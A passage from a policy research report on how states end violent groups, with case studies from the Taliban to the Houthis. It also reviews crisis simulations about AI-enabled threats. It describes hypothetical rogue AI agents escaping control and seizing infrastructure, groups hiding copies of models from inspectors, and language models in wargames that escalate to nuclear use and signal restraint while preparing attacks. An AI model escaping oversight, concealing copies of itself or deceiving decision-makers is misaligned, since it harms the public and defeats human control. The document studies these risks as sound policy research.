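| Police and intelligence work | 40% | 5% | 46% |
| It achieved its aims | 10% | 26% | 7% |
| Military force | 7% | 21% | 5% |

Police ended nearly half of the non-insurgent groups but almost none of the insurgent ones. Armies did better against insurgents, though more insurgent groups won than were defeated by military force. Jones and Libicki's own figure for the share of insurgent groups ended by force is 19%, because they include four groups that splintered. Another 42 insurgent groups were still active.

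A group's size and aims also mattered. Police rarely put an end to a group with more than 1,000 members, and groups with over 10,000 won more than a quarter of the time. Groups with narrow aims, such as changing one policy, were more likely to turn to politics. No group that wanted a social revolution or an empire achieved it.

### What the percentages mean

The 43% that turned to politics include groups that reached peace settlements with governments, but also small protest groups that carried out a few attacks and then returned to legal campaigning. In *How Terrorism Ends* (2009), the historian Audrey Kurth Cronin found that fewer than one in five groups had negotiated at all.

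The 7% for military force is also easy to misread. It means that force ended 20 of the 268 groups, and doesn't show how often force works when governments try it. If governments had relied mainly on their armies against only 40 of the groups, those 20 endings would mean a success rate of 50%. RAND's *U.S. Should Rethink* (2008), a press release about the study, describes the 7% as the share of cases in which force "was effective", which sounds like a success rate.

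Later research gives a more favourable picture of governments' chances against insurgents. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies. Governments won 28, insurgents won 26, 19 had mixed outcomes and 16 were ongoing. The government victories could combine fighting, policing and political concessions, so they don't show that force alone succeeded.

Many of the groups in terrorism databases were also very minor. *Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) cites a German group whose only recorded attack was to throw bags of paint at the interior ministry. Price kept only groups with at least four attacks and one death, plus a few on official terrorism lists, and found that these groups last much longer than earlier research suggested. A government facing a serious opponent should therefore expect a longer struggle than the RAND averages imply.

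### Why force looks worse than it is

Governments usually send soldiers against groups that the police can't handle. Comparing the results of policing and military force is therefore misleading, because they were used against different opponents (a selection effect).

Suppose a country faces 100 weak groups and 100 strong ones. Its police could defeat 60 of the weak groups but only 5 of the strong ones, while its army could defeat 20 of the strong ones, so the government sends the police after the weak groups and the army after the strong ones. The police then succeed 60% of the time and the army 20%, which makes the police look three times as effective, even though the army is four times as effective against strong groups.

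The RAND data fit this pattern. Nearly two-thirds of the groups had fewer than 100 members, and governments rarely used military force against groups that small. Jones and Libicki therefore have good reason to recommend police for small groups, but their figures can't show how much worse an army would have done.

Selection can also make negotiation look better than it is, because governments often settle with groups that have already run out of better options. In El Salvador, the FMLN guerrillas and the government had fought to a stalemate, and the guerrillas were losing Soviet support. Diplomats did much to bring about the peace agreement of January 1992, but a decade of war had also shown both sides that neither could win. Policing can also make a government's offer more attractive. In the 1980s, Italy offered shorter sentences to terrorists who gave information, which appealed to people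 facing a long time in prison, and 389 had accepted by 1989.

Jones and Libicki's main example of successful force also depended on local tribes and police. In 2006 al-Qaeda in Iraq dominated Anbar province, but the tribes turned against it after it killed tribal leaders and took over their smuggling business. They sent their young men, including former insurgents, into the police, and the force in Ramadi doubled to 8,000 in a few months. These recruits knew who the al-Qaeda members were, which American troops did not, and American deaths in the province fell from roughly 30 a month to three in June 2007.

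The success in Anbar didn't last. Jones and Libicki said in 2008 that the organisation was not yet beaten. It survived, became Islamic State, and in 2014 captured Fallujah and then Mosul.

### Killing or capturing the leader

A government that can't destroy a group may try to remove its leader. Three political scientists studied whether this works and reached conflicting answers.

In a 2009 study, Jenna Jordan examined 298 attempts from 1945 onwards to remove a group's leaders, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The group usually did not collapse within two years, and some groups seemed to last longer than they would have if the state had left their leaders alone. In a 2019 book, Jordan attributes the Hamas leadership's survival of 81 targeting incidents to a well-organised bureaucracy, social services and local support, according to a review from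 NDU Press (2023).

Price studied how long 207 terrorist groups lasted between 1970 and 2008, and 204 cases in which a state killed or captured one of their leaders. He found that losing a leader made a group significantly more likely to end. He thinks Jordan's two-year limit is too strict because the damage may take longer to appear. He also thinks terrorist groups find it unusually hard to replace a leader because they are violent, secretive and held together by shared beliefs.

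The third study, *Does Decapitation Work?* (Johnston 2012), deals most directly with selection. A government often catches a group's leader when the government is already winning, so the group's later collapse may have had little to do with the capture. The study compares successful attempts to capture or kill leaders with failed ones, because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1916, for example, American agents poisoned the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's coffee, but he drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill.

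Johnston found 118 attempts by states to remove guerrilla leaders, in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Of these attempts, 46 succeeded. Compared with a failed attempt, a successful one raised the chance that the war ended that year by about 27 percentage points, and the chance of a government victory by about 32 points. Attacks also became less frequent and the violence less deadly.

These researchers disagree partly because they asked different questions. A group can survive for more than two years after losing its leader, as Jordan found, and still end sooner than it otherwise would have, as Price found. They also made different comparisons. If states mostly hunt the leaders of the toughest groups, those groups will tend to outlast others whether or not they lose a leader. Johnston's method avoids much of that problem, so his study is probably the best evidence that removing a leader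 can help.

Johnston's result is about successful attempts, but a government has to decide whether to make an attempt that may fail. He acknowledges that his comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the benefits of success and how much from the harm of failure. Suppose a war has a 20% chance of ending this year if the government leaves the leader alone, 37% if it removes him, and 10% if it tries and fails. These figures are invented, but the 27-point gap between success and failure is Johnston's. With his success rate of 39%, an attempt gives the war about a 20.5% chance of ending this year, almost the same as leaving the leader alone.

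The group's age may explain some of the remaining conflict. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation Tactics Against Terrorist Groups*, a later chapter by Price, finds that removing a leader harms a group less as it gets older, and may eventually not harm it at all. Hamas is decades old and has its own bureaucracy, so it fits Price's finding as well as it fits Jordan's.

### Five confrontations

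Averages don't show the order in which governments tried different methods. These five cases show how timing, escalation and governments' ability to reach the groups affected one another, but they are too few and too unusual to show which method works best.

| Confrontation | Whom did delay favour? | Could the government reach someone who could deliver? | How far did it escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
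| United States and Taliban, 1998–2001 | Al-Qaeda, which was planning a larger attack | Yes, but he refused | A 20-year war |
| Japan and Aum Shinrikyo, up to 1995 | Aum, which was making nerve gas | Yes, but he wanted a catastrophe | A gas attack on the Tokyo subway |
| United States and REvil, 2021–22 | Neither side clearly | Mainly through Russia | Hacked servers and arrests |
| Russia and Wagner, June 2023 | Wagner until the deal, then the state | Yes, within a day | Wagner shot down aircraft, and its leader later died |
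| United States and Houthis, 2025 | Neither side clearly | Yes, through Oman | Seven weeks of bombing |

#### The Taliban and bin Laden

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa and killed more than 200 people. The United States soon knew that Osama bin Laden was responsible and that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, were sheltering him. American and Saudi officials had already asked the Taliban to give him up. On 20 August the United States fired cruise missiles at his camps and at a factory in Sudan. The strikes had no discernible effect on al-Qaeda, according to Jones and Libicki.

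Two days later the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, telephoned the State Department to complain, so the two sides could make contact. Prince Turki, the head of Saudi intelligence, said that Omar had agreed in June to hand bin Laden over but angrily refused in September. The missiles may have changed Omar's mind, or he may never have intended to hand bin Laden over. American officials kept raising the handover, and the UN imposed sanctions in 1999 and tightened them in 2000.

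Between December 1998 and May 1999, while these talks continued, American officials considered several strikes on places where bin Laden might be. They held back because the intelligence was uncertain and they feared killing bystanders. Each decision was reasonable on its own, but together they gave al-Qaeda time to prepare the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In October 2001, after the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Taliban offered to discuss sending Osama bin Laden to a third country if the United States stopped and provided evidence against him. President George W. Bush refused. The offer might have been a way to gain time, but nobody tested it. The Taliban lost power within weeks, but bin Laden escaped and lived until 2011, and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021.

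#### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a wealthy Japanese religious group whose leader, Shōkō Asahara, predicted a world war that only his followers would survive. It recruited scientists and engineers and built a chemical weapons plant near Mount Fuji.

The police had warnings about Aum. In 1989 Aum members murdered a lawyer who represented worried parents of followers, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994 the group released the nerve gas sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife had been poisoned. Later that year investigators found traces of sarin's ingredients near an Aum compound, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995.

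Japanese police moved slowly against the religious group Aum Shinrikyo, partly because of the law. Japan had strengthened protections for religion after the Second World War, and the police were cautious about complaints against registered religious groups. The law also limited preventive surveillance, and the police knew little about chemical weapons. By March 1995 they were ready to raid Aum's sites, but its leaders found out. On 20 March members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, apparently to disrupt the raid, killing at least 12 people and injuring more than 5,000.

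The raids went ahead two days later, when about 2,500 police searched 25 sites. By mid-May the police had arrested more than 200 members and found Asahara. Jones and Libicki say Aum had ceased to exist as a terrorist organisation by 1997. Some followers still wanted revenge, and in 2000 Russian police arrested former members who had stockpiled weapons for attacks intended to free Asahara.

The government could have gained little by negotiating with Aum, although the group had a lawyer, a spokesman and known addresses, because Asahara wanted a catastrophe that no government could agree to. The police could have acted much earlier. If they had connected the murders to Aum in 1989, they might have stopped it before it made any sarin.

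#### REvil

REvil was a ransomware gang whose core members were in Russia. In July 2021 it attacked customers of the software company Kaseya, affecting as many as 1,500 businesses, and demanded $70 million. President Joe Biden had raised ransomware with Vladimir Putin at a summit in June. On 9 July he called Putin and warned that the United States would act if Russia didn't. REvil's websites disappeared four days later, for reasons that are still unclear.

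The FBI had obtained a key that could unlock the files of REvil's victims, but kept it secret for almost three weeks to avoid revealing a planned operation against the gang. REvil disappeared before the operation began, so the victims' wait served no purpose.

The gang returned in September. In October, agencies from several countries hacked its servers and forced it offline, and in November the United States announced charges against two men, one of whom Polish police had arrested. In January 2022 Russia's security service raided the homes of 14 suspected members and said it had acted at Washington's request.

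The United States could combine diplomacy and force against the ransomware gang REvil because its cyber operations did not kill anyone or threaten Russia's territory. But Russia's cooperation depended on relations between the two governments, and it ended after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian prosecutors pursued offences involving stolen payment cards, not the attacks on American companies. In 2025, a court convicted several members but released them because they had already served their time. REvil did not recover, but other gangs continued to carry out ransomware attacks.

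#### Wagner

Wagner was a private army that fought for Russia in Ukraine. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had publicly insulted the defence minister for months. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of them. On 23 June he rebelled. His men took over a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft on the way.

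The Kremlin opened a criminal case, and Putin called the rebellion treason on television. By the evening of 24 June, Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, had arranged a deal by telephone. Wagner would turn back, the state would drop the charges, and Prigozhin would move to Belarus. The talks were quick because Prigozhin could order the column to stop and his men obeyed.

Russia could have fought the column, but Russian soldiers would then have been killing one another near Moscow during a war. After the deal, Wagner handed over its heavy weapons and the state no longer had much to fear from it. Prigozhin died in a plane crash on 23 August. The Kremlin denied killing him, while American officials thought an explosion had probably brought the plane down. The deal ended the immediate danger without that fighting, but his death made the commitment problem worse for any later offer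 of this kind.

#### The Houthis

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023 over the war in Gaza. The United States and Britain began bombing them in January 2024, but the Houthis kept attacking ships. They stopped when a ceasefire began in Gaza in January 2025, but in March they threatened Israeli ships again because Israel was blocking aid. On 15 March the United States began a much larger bombing campaign.

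American forces hit more than 1,000 Houthi targets in seven weeks. The campaign reportedly cost over $1 billion, and the Houthis shot down several American drones. Strikes on a fuel port and a migrant detention centre killed scores of people. On 6 May, Oman announced a truce in which the United States and the Houthis agreed not to attack each other. The truce covered American ships. President Trump said the Houthis had capitulated.

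The truce did not cover Israel, and the Houthis kept firing missiles at it. In July they sank two cargo ships and killed several sailors. They paused their attacks after another ceasefire in Gaza that October. The bombing may have helped secure the truce, but it did not make the Red Sea safe for everyone, one of Trump's stated aims.

The Houthis were not attacking American ships in early March, before the bombing, so the truce gave Washington roughly what it already had. A government might still want a promise not to attack rather than just a pause in attacks, but Washington could have asked for one before the bombing, because Oman was already available as an intermediary.

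### What carries over to an AI-enabled group

Aum is the closest match of the five to a powerful AI-enabled group. It had money, skilled scientists and legal protection. It was building something the Japanese police didn't understand, so they had to borrow chemical warfare experts from the army. Police who wanted to seize an AI laboratory would need similar help, and their best source of expertise might be the company they were investigating or one of its competitors.

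Aum also shows that a group can turn violent when it learns that a raid is coming. An AI-enabled group might react less violently, since it could save its model by copying it.

Host states will also matter in responding to an AI-enabled group. Such a group's stolen models and rented servers will often be in countries with reasons to refuse or delay help, as Afghanistan and Russia had in earlier cases. The Taliban refused to give up bin Laden, and Russia helped against REvil only while it suited the Kremlin.

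RAND's findings on size apply poorly to AI-enabled groups. Police do well against small groups because small groups are usually weak, and a group of 50 with powerful AI might not be. Police would still have only 50 people to identify and arrest, so police work could remain the best approach if officers acted before the group could defend itself. But they might get less help from the public. The tribesmen in Anbar knew who belonged to al-Qaeda because they lived in the same neighbourhoods, whereas an AI-enabled group's neighbours may not know what it does.

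The research on leaders is a poor guide to AI companies. Price contrasts terrorist leaders with company executives, who answer to boards and work within established rules. The research is a better guide to young criminal gangs, though a gang's AI model would outlast its leader.

In December 1992 the UN certified that the FMLN, the guerrilla movement in El Salvador, had given up all its weapons. In May 1993 a secret arms store exploded, and the FMLN then admitted to 114 more in three countries. The peace survived because UN monitors were still there to oversee the destruction of the weapons and the FMLN didn't want to lose its future in politics. A settlement with an AI-enabled group might survive the discovery of a hidden copy of its model for similar reasons, although inspectors can't count copies the way the monitors counted weapons.

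The pace of those talks would be harder to repeat. El Salvador's negotiators took 21 months to go from their first framework agreement to the final accords. In that time, at the slower rate of progress that Barnett cites, a group that kept up with the latest methods could get almost seven times as much work from its existing chips, unless it had agreed to an early freeze on training.

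## What have officials and AI models chosen in simulated crises?

None of the groups in those conflicts had advanced AI. To see how officials might handle a group that did, researchers have invented crises and asked officials and other experts what they would do. Some researchers have also had AI models play the leaders of rival states. These exercises can show what decision-makers disagree about and which tools they lack, but they are poor evidence of what would work, because the organisers usually decide in advance what happens next.

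### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 players met as the Principals Committee, the department heads who advise the US president in a national security crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

The four runs had 50 players: 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Seven of the officials were or had been principals. Analysts filled 11 of the 12 seats in the third run, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former officials.

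The story took place 12 to 18 months in the future. It began with a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun taking over factories, for no known reason.

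The players' advice depended above all on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | What it meant for relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China should preferably join |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Close cooperation |

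The government couldn't do all of these at once. If it rushed forces towards Taiwan, it could hardly expect Beijing's help in containing a rogue AI. Suppose mobilising against China is worth 10 if China launched the attack and −20 if it didn't. Mobilising then makes sense only if officials are more than two-thirds sure that China was responsible. If they think the three suspects are equally likely, they are only one-third sure.

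Some measures were useful no matter who was responsible, and would not start a war with the wrong country. Players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. RAND calls these "no-regret" responses, which slightly overstates the case, because cutting off a data centre hurts its customers even when it is the right precaution.

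Players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. When they were unsure, they favoured more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. This is dangerous because officials would feel the most pressure to act in the first hours after an attack, when they would know least about who was responsible.

In every run, players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines across the country. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical industries. Many robots would be imported, and the government would need help from the firms that made and operated them. Some players wanted physical off switches, in case an attacker had taken over a machine's software. In two runs, players also worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

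Once players knew about the rogue AI, they had to guess its goals, because it didn't communicate with them. They wanted to understand its motives and psychology better so that they could try to contact it. In all four runs they also wanted to attack it but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They all thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and wanted a private channel to Beijing that both sides had set up beforehand. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to coordinate any of this.

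Two groups disagreed about what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

The exercise suggests that the United States would struggle to use force well in such a crisis, since even former senior officials couldn't say what they would attack or with what. It doesn't show that officials prefer force to talks, because the organisers had written an AI that stayed silent, so players had nobody to negotiate with.

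### Criminals using a state-backed model

Three European exercises simulated something closer to a crisis that criminals could cause with existing technology. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes these exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

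In the story, criminals were using an advanced model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The cabinet could therefore put pressure on the developer, but doing so meant admitting its own failure and damaging an asset it considered strategic. The cabinet also had no reliable way to test the model's risks itself, so it depended on what the developer chose to reveal.

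Public money thus gave the government influence over the company, but also a reason not to use that influence. Players suggested using funding and government contracts to get more information from developers. That would work best if the government set the conditions before paying, because a cabinet that has already promoted a company as a national champion has much to lose from a public dispute with it.

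In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT could no longer solve the problem, because criminals could switch to the new model and nobody could withdraw it. Players discussed protecting critical systems, including by simulating attacks on them. They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. Wider sharing could help more countries defend themselves, but it might reveal what the government knew and how it had found out.

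Throughout, officials argued about whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine operational problem. This took time they needed to respond, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. For example, a government might decide that the cabinet must meet if attacks close five hospitals in a week.

Such a threshold would have to count the total damage from many small attacks, because criminals with automated tools could cause a disaster without any single attack looking exceptional. Publishing the threshold could help an attacker stay just below it. A threshold for calling a meeting can be much lower than one for using force, because a needless meeting does little harm.

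Players also wanted reviews of how exposed their infrastructure was, their own experts to assess AI models, and international arrangements that could start quickly. They found specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than silence or a general warning. These were the priorities of officials in three countries, but the exercises did not test whether the measures would have changed the outcome.

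### Stalling and acting at once

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran three exercises about deadly cyberattacks by states. Senior experts from government, business, universities and think tanks played cabinet members. At the end, the organisers asked each player whether the United States was at war. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) concludes that American policymakers have no coherent framework for thinking about conflicts involving such attacks.

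| | Russia scenario | China scenario | Iran scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Winter power cuts | Poisoned water in Chicago | Breach of the Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A few, indirectly | Tens | Thousands |
| Confidence about who did it | Very low | Low | High |
| "Are we at war?" | 6 yes, 4 no | 9 yes, 2 no | 8 yes, 1 no |

In the Russia scenario, one private security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, while another suspected activist hackers. Some players were ready to blame Moscow publicly and begin retaliating before they had proof. Others thought allies would not support retaliation without proof, and some wanted to be able to back down if the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. One player said, "We need to stall for time, yet take forceful action."

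The players would have had to wait for some of the options they wanted anyway. Those with cyber expertise explained that the United States did not keep cyberattacks ready for every target and might need weeks to prepare one against Russian infrastructure. Some players also disliked secret cyber operations because the American public would not see them. Both concerns could push a government towards bombing, which is quicker to arrange and easier to show on television, even when it is a worse way to stop the attacker.

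The Iran scenario produced immediate calls for military strikes, and some players discussed overthrowing the regime. In the other two scenarios, fear of a world war held players back. According to Harding and colleagues, the high death toll and Iran's relative weakness probably both contributed to the difference. They can't separate these causes, because Iran was the weakest opponent and had also caused the most deaths and left the clearest evidence. They would like to run 30 to 40 more games that change one factor at a time.

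Officials might see an AI-enabled group that killed thousands of people much as players saw Iran in this exercise, as guilty and too weak to start a world war. But if the group's servers were in China, a strike on them would risk a world war, the danger that restrained players in the other two scenarios.

Most players in all three CSIS games thought that the attacker's intent didn't matter, but RAND's players wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had caused an attack by accident. This is probably because the attackers in CSIS's scenarios were states with an obvious motive, while RAND's players had to consider the possibility that nobody had ordered the attack. A government used to judging states by the results of their actions could respond too harshly to a company whose agents had escaped during a test.

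### How much time players thought they had

Two more exercises in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series show how beliefs about AI affected the choice between aggressive and cautious responses. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran one of them, Two Moonshots, six times. In its scenario, China started a $200 billion programme to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked the US government for support.

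Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They also considered measures that might destabilize US-China relations. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The calls for aggressive action fit the theory of preventive force. The exercise also shows that much could depend on a technical claim officials can't check. The American company had an interest in making its achievement sound decisive, since it was asking for help.

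Viral Uplift dealt with AI-designed diseases. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an accidentally released virus caused a pandemic, and several states and private groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people trying to misuse them, and when to threaten or use force. Their highest priority was better biological monitoring and early warning. As in Robot Insurgency, they found defences that would be useful no matter who was responsible.

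### Language models as leaders

Officials in a real crisis might ask an AI model for advice, so the models' tendencies matter too. In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave five language models control of simulated countries for a 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases with nuclear weapons, and that none reduced tensions over the course of a game.

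Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that models' responses "can be more aggressive" than experts' and changed with details of the scenario.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 nuclear crisis games with 329 turns in total. Each model led one of two nuclear powers and chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an actual move. A model could therefore promise restraint while preparing an attack.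 Occasionally the program replaced a model's move with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model was told the escalation was unintended.

No model withdrew or gave in to its opponent, though some reduced the violence. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying. They readily used nuclear weapons but rarely launched full strategic attacks.

The results changed sharply when games had a deadline. Against the other two models, Claude won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of those with one. The totals imply that Claude played six games of each kind, while GPT-5.2 played four without a deadline and eight with one. These are too few games to establish how large the effect is.

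The game's design may explain part of the escalation. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the models a reason not to surrender that has little to do with how they would advise a minister. Payne's tournament also had no human players, so its results can't show whether experts would have been more cautious under the same rules.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) used simpler games and far more of them. Four models each played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, making 320 in all:

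| Version of the game | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Basic rules | 65% |
| More players | 81% |
| Players can communicate | 42.5% |
| Players know the game will last exactly ten rounds | 100% |

Game theory has a standard explanation for the last result. In the final round, players have no future cooperation to protect, so each expects the other to attack. That gives them a reason to attack in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Communication prevented some wars, which is mildly encouraging for diplomacy, but more than two-fifths of the games with communication still ended in war.

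Both studies suggest that an official who consults a model about an ultimatum could, as a precaution, ask the same question with and without the deadline. If the advice changes from waiting to attacking, he should find out whether the deadline justifies the change or the model is reacting to the wording.

### Comparing models with people

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison between AI models and human players. Six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, received the same briefings and choices as MBA students who had done four exercises at American universities. Three exercises dealt with international tensions in the Middle East, the Arctic and around Taiwan, and the fourth with an American wildfire. In each round, each team or model made one economic, one security and one political decision,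 with three to six options for each.

In the first round, models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That is barely better than chance, since picking at random from three to six options would match a student's choice 17% to 33% of the time. Agreement was highest in the wildfire exercise and lowest in the Arctic one.

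Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. All six models escalated by a statistically significant amount, but mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk. An official who read only a model's reasoning might therefore miss how forceful its recommendation was.

The study can't show whose choices were better. The students were not experienced officials, and agreeing with them doesn't prove good judgement. The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, so consulting several models may provide less independent advice than it seems to.

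A model's caution also depends on how people set it up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that simple interventions can change how far models escalate, and describes a benchmark in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites a finding that models made different value judgements in Arabic and English, and investigates whether cultural associations in another language could make models more restrained.

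This is reassuring if a government tests its system carefully, since it need not accept the default behaviour of the model it buys. But an adviser who wants a war could adjust the instructions until the model recommends one, then present the answer as neutral analysis. The president would need to see the instructions as well as the model's answer.

### When people rely on the advice

An aggressive model does little harm if officials recognise bad advice. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that the military group had a more accurate view of AI's abilities and was less prone to automation bias.

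The study suggests that training can help, but that procedures can undo the benefit if they require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. West Point's results may not apply to cabinet ministers, many of whom have had no military training. Ministers would be reading a model's advice late at night after several attacks, perhaps with no time to ask an expert.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on 21 July 2026 in which a bipartisan group from two congressional committees defended the United States against an AI agent playing Beijing. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI systems that schedule cargo, and needed three more tokens there than its opponent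 to win a target.

The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport sites, it attacked the commercial software and computer services connecting them. Finally, it targeted the data that people and machines used to plan deliveries. It aimed to delay American forces rather than cause lasting damage.

CSIS thinks this shows how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, and suggests using the same method for non-state groups. One game is weak evidence for the first claim, because an agent could be good at finding undefended targets without choosing the ones that Chinese officers would. Imitating an AI-enabled group would be even harder, because a new group might lack the published doctrine and long record of operations that an agent can learn from in China's case. The method could still help a government find weaknesses in its own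 plans, even if the agent doesn't imitate the adversary accurately.

### How much the exercises can prove

The human exercises involved few people. In the Russia scenario, six of the ten players voted "yes". Even if they had been a random sample of American officials, that result would be consistent with anything from about 26% to 88% of all officials agreeing. The organisers chose the players, who voted after a long discussion in which a few persuasive people could have swayed the rest, so each game is closer to one observation than to ten.

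RAND looked for participants who worked on AI or national security, or had shown an interest in AI. They might take a rogue AI more seriously, and understand it better, than a typical cabinet would. RAND also designed Robot Insurgency to emphasise the loss of control over AI, so the exercise can't show how likely such a crisis is.

The scripts limit what these exercises can show about force and diplomacy. In Robot Insurgency, players received the same news in the second half whatever they had recommended in the first, so no strike could succeed or backfire and no offer could end the attacks. Players also learned who was responsible after a week, whereas Australia waited twelve weeks to hear about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

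Players in an exercise don't risk losing a relative, an election or a real war. This could make them bolder than they would be in office, or more patient because no angry public is demanding revenge. The bias could go either way, so readers can't correct for it by assuming that real officials would be more cautious.

Games between AI models can be repeated enough times to solve the problem of small samples, but they don't solve the other problems. More runs show only how a particular model tends to act under particular instructions, and its successor may act differently. The three models Payne tested all have stronger successors already.

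*When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, describes a larger study that collected results from 1,090 people in 394 games about deterrence. The study recorded what players would have done without a threat and what they did after receiving one, so the researchers could see when a threat had changed someone's mind. That is hard to see in real life, where a threat that works leaves no attack to observe. But the games can't show whether officials in a real crisis would make the same choices.

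A similar design could compare talks with force against an AI-enabled group. In the RAND Robot Insurgency, European and CSIS cyberattack exercises, nobody played a group leader who could make demands, accept an offer or secretly keep a copy of the model. Adding that player, and letting the government's choices affect later events, would test the choice between talks and force, which these exercises mostly left out.

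## How could authorities decide between talks and force?

A government choosing between negotiating with a group and attacking it can start by estimating the harm it expects from each option. The calculations below illustrate which facts the decision depends on. Their numbers are invented, in arbitrary units of harm, because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI-enabled group.

### Comparing the expected losses

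While talks continue, the group does some harm, w. The two sides may then reach a deal that holds, with probability a. If they don't, the group keeps its capability and does damage D. The expected loss from talks is:

w + (1 − a)D

A strike has its own cost, k, which includes deaths and harm to bystanders. It disables the group with probability q. If it fails, the government suffers D and also some added harm, e, from retaliation or from another state joining in. The expected loss from a strike is:

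k + (1 − q)(D + e)

Suppose D = 100, w = 5, a = 0.5, k = 10, q = 0.7 and e = 50. Talks cost 5 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, and a strike costs 10 + 0.3 × 150 = 55. Changing one or two of these numbers breaks the tie:

| What changes | Talks | Strike | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 55 | Tie |
| A deal is more likely to hold (a = 0.7) | 35 | 55 | Talks |
| A strike is more likely to work (q = 0.8) | 55 | 40 | Strike |
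| Officials can't reach anyone (a = 0) | 105 | 55 | Strike |
| Officials can't reach anyone or find the group's machines (a = 0, q = 0.2) | 105 | 130 | Talks, though doing nothing costs 100 |
| The strike hits the wrong target (q = 0) | 55 | 160 | Talks |

A failed strike does more damage than failed talks, so the choice depends more on the strike's chance of success than on that of the talks. If the strike's chance of success rises by 10 percentage points, the talks' chance has to rise by 15 points for the two options to remain equally good.

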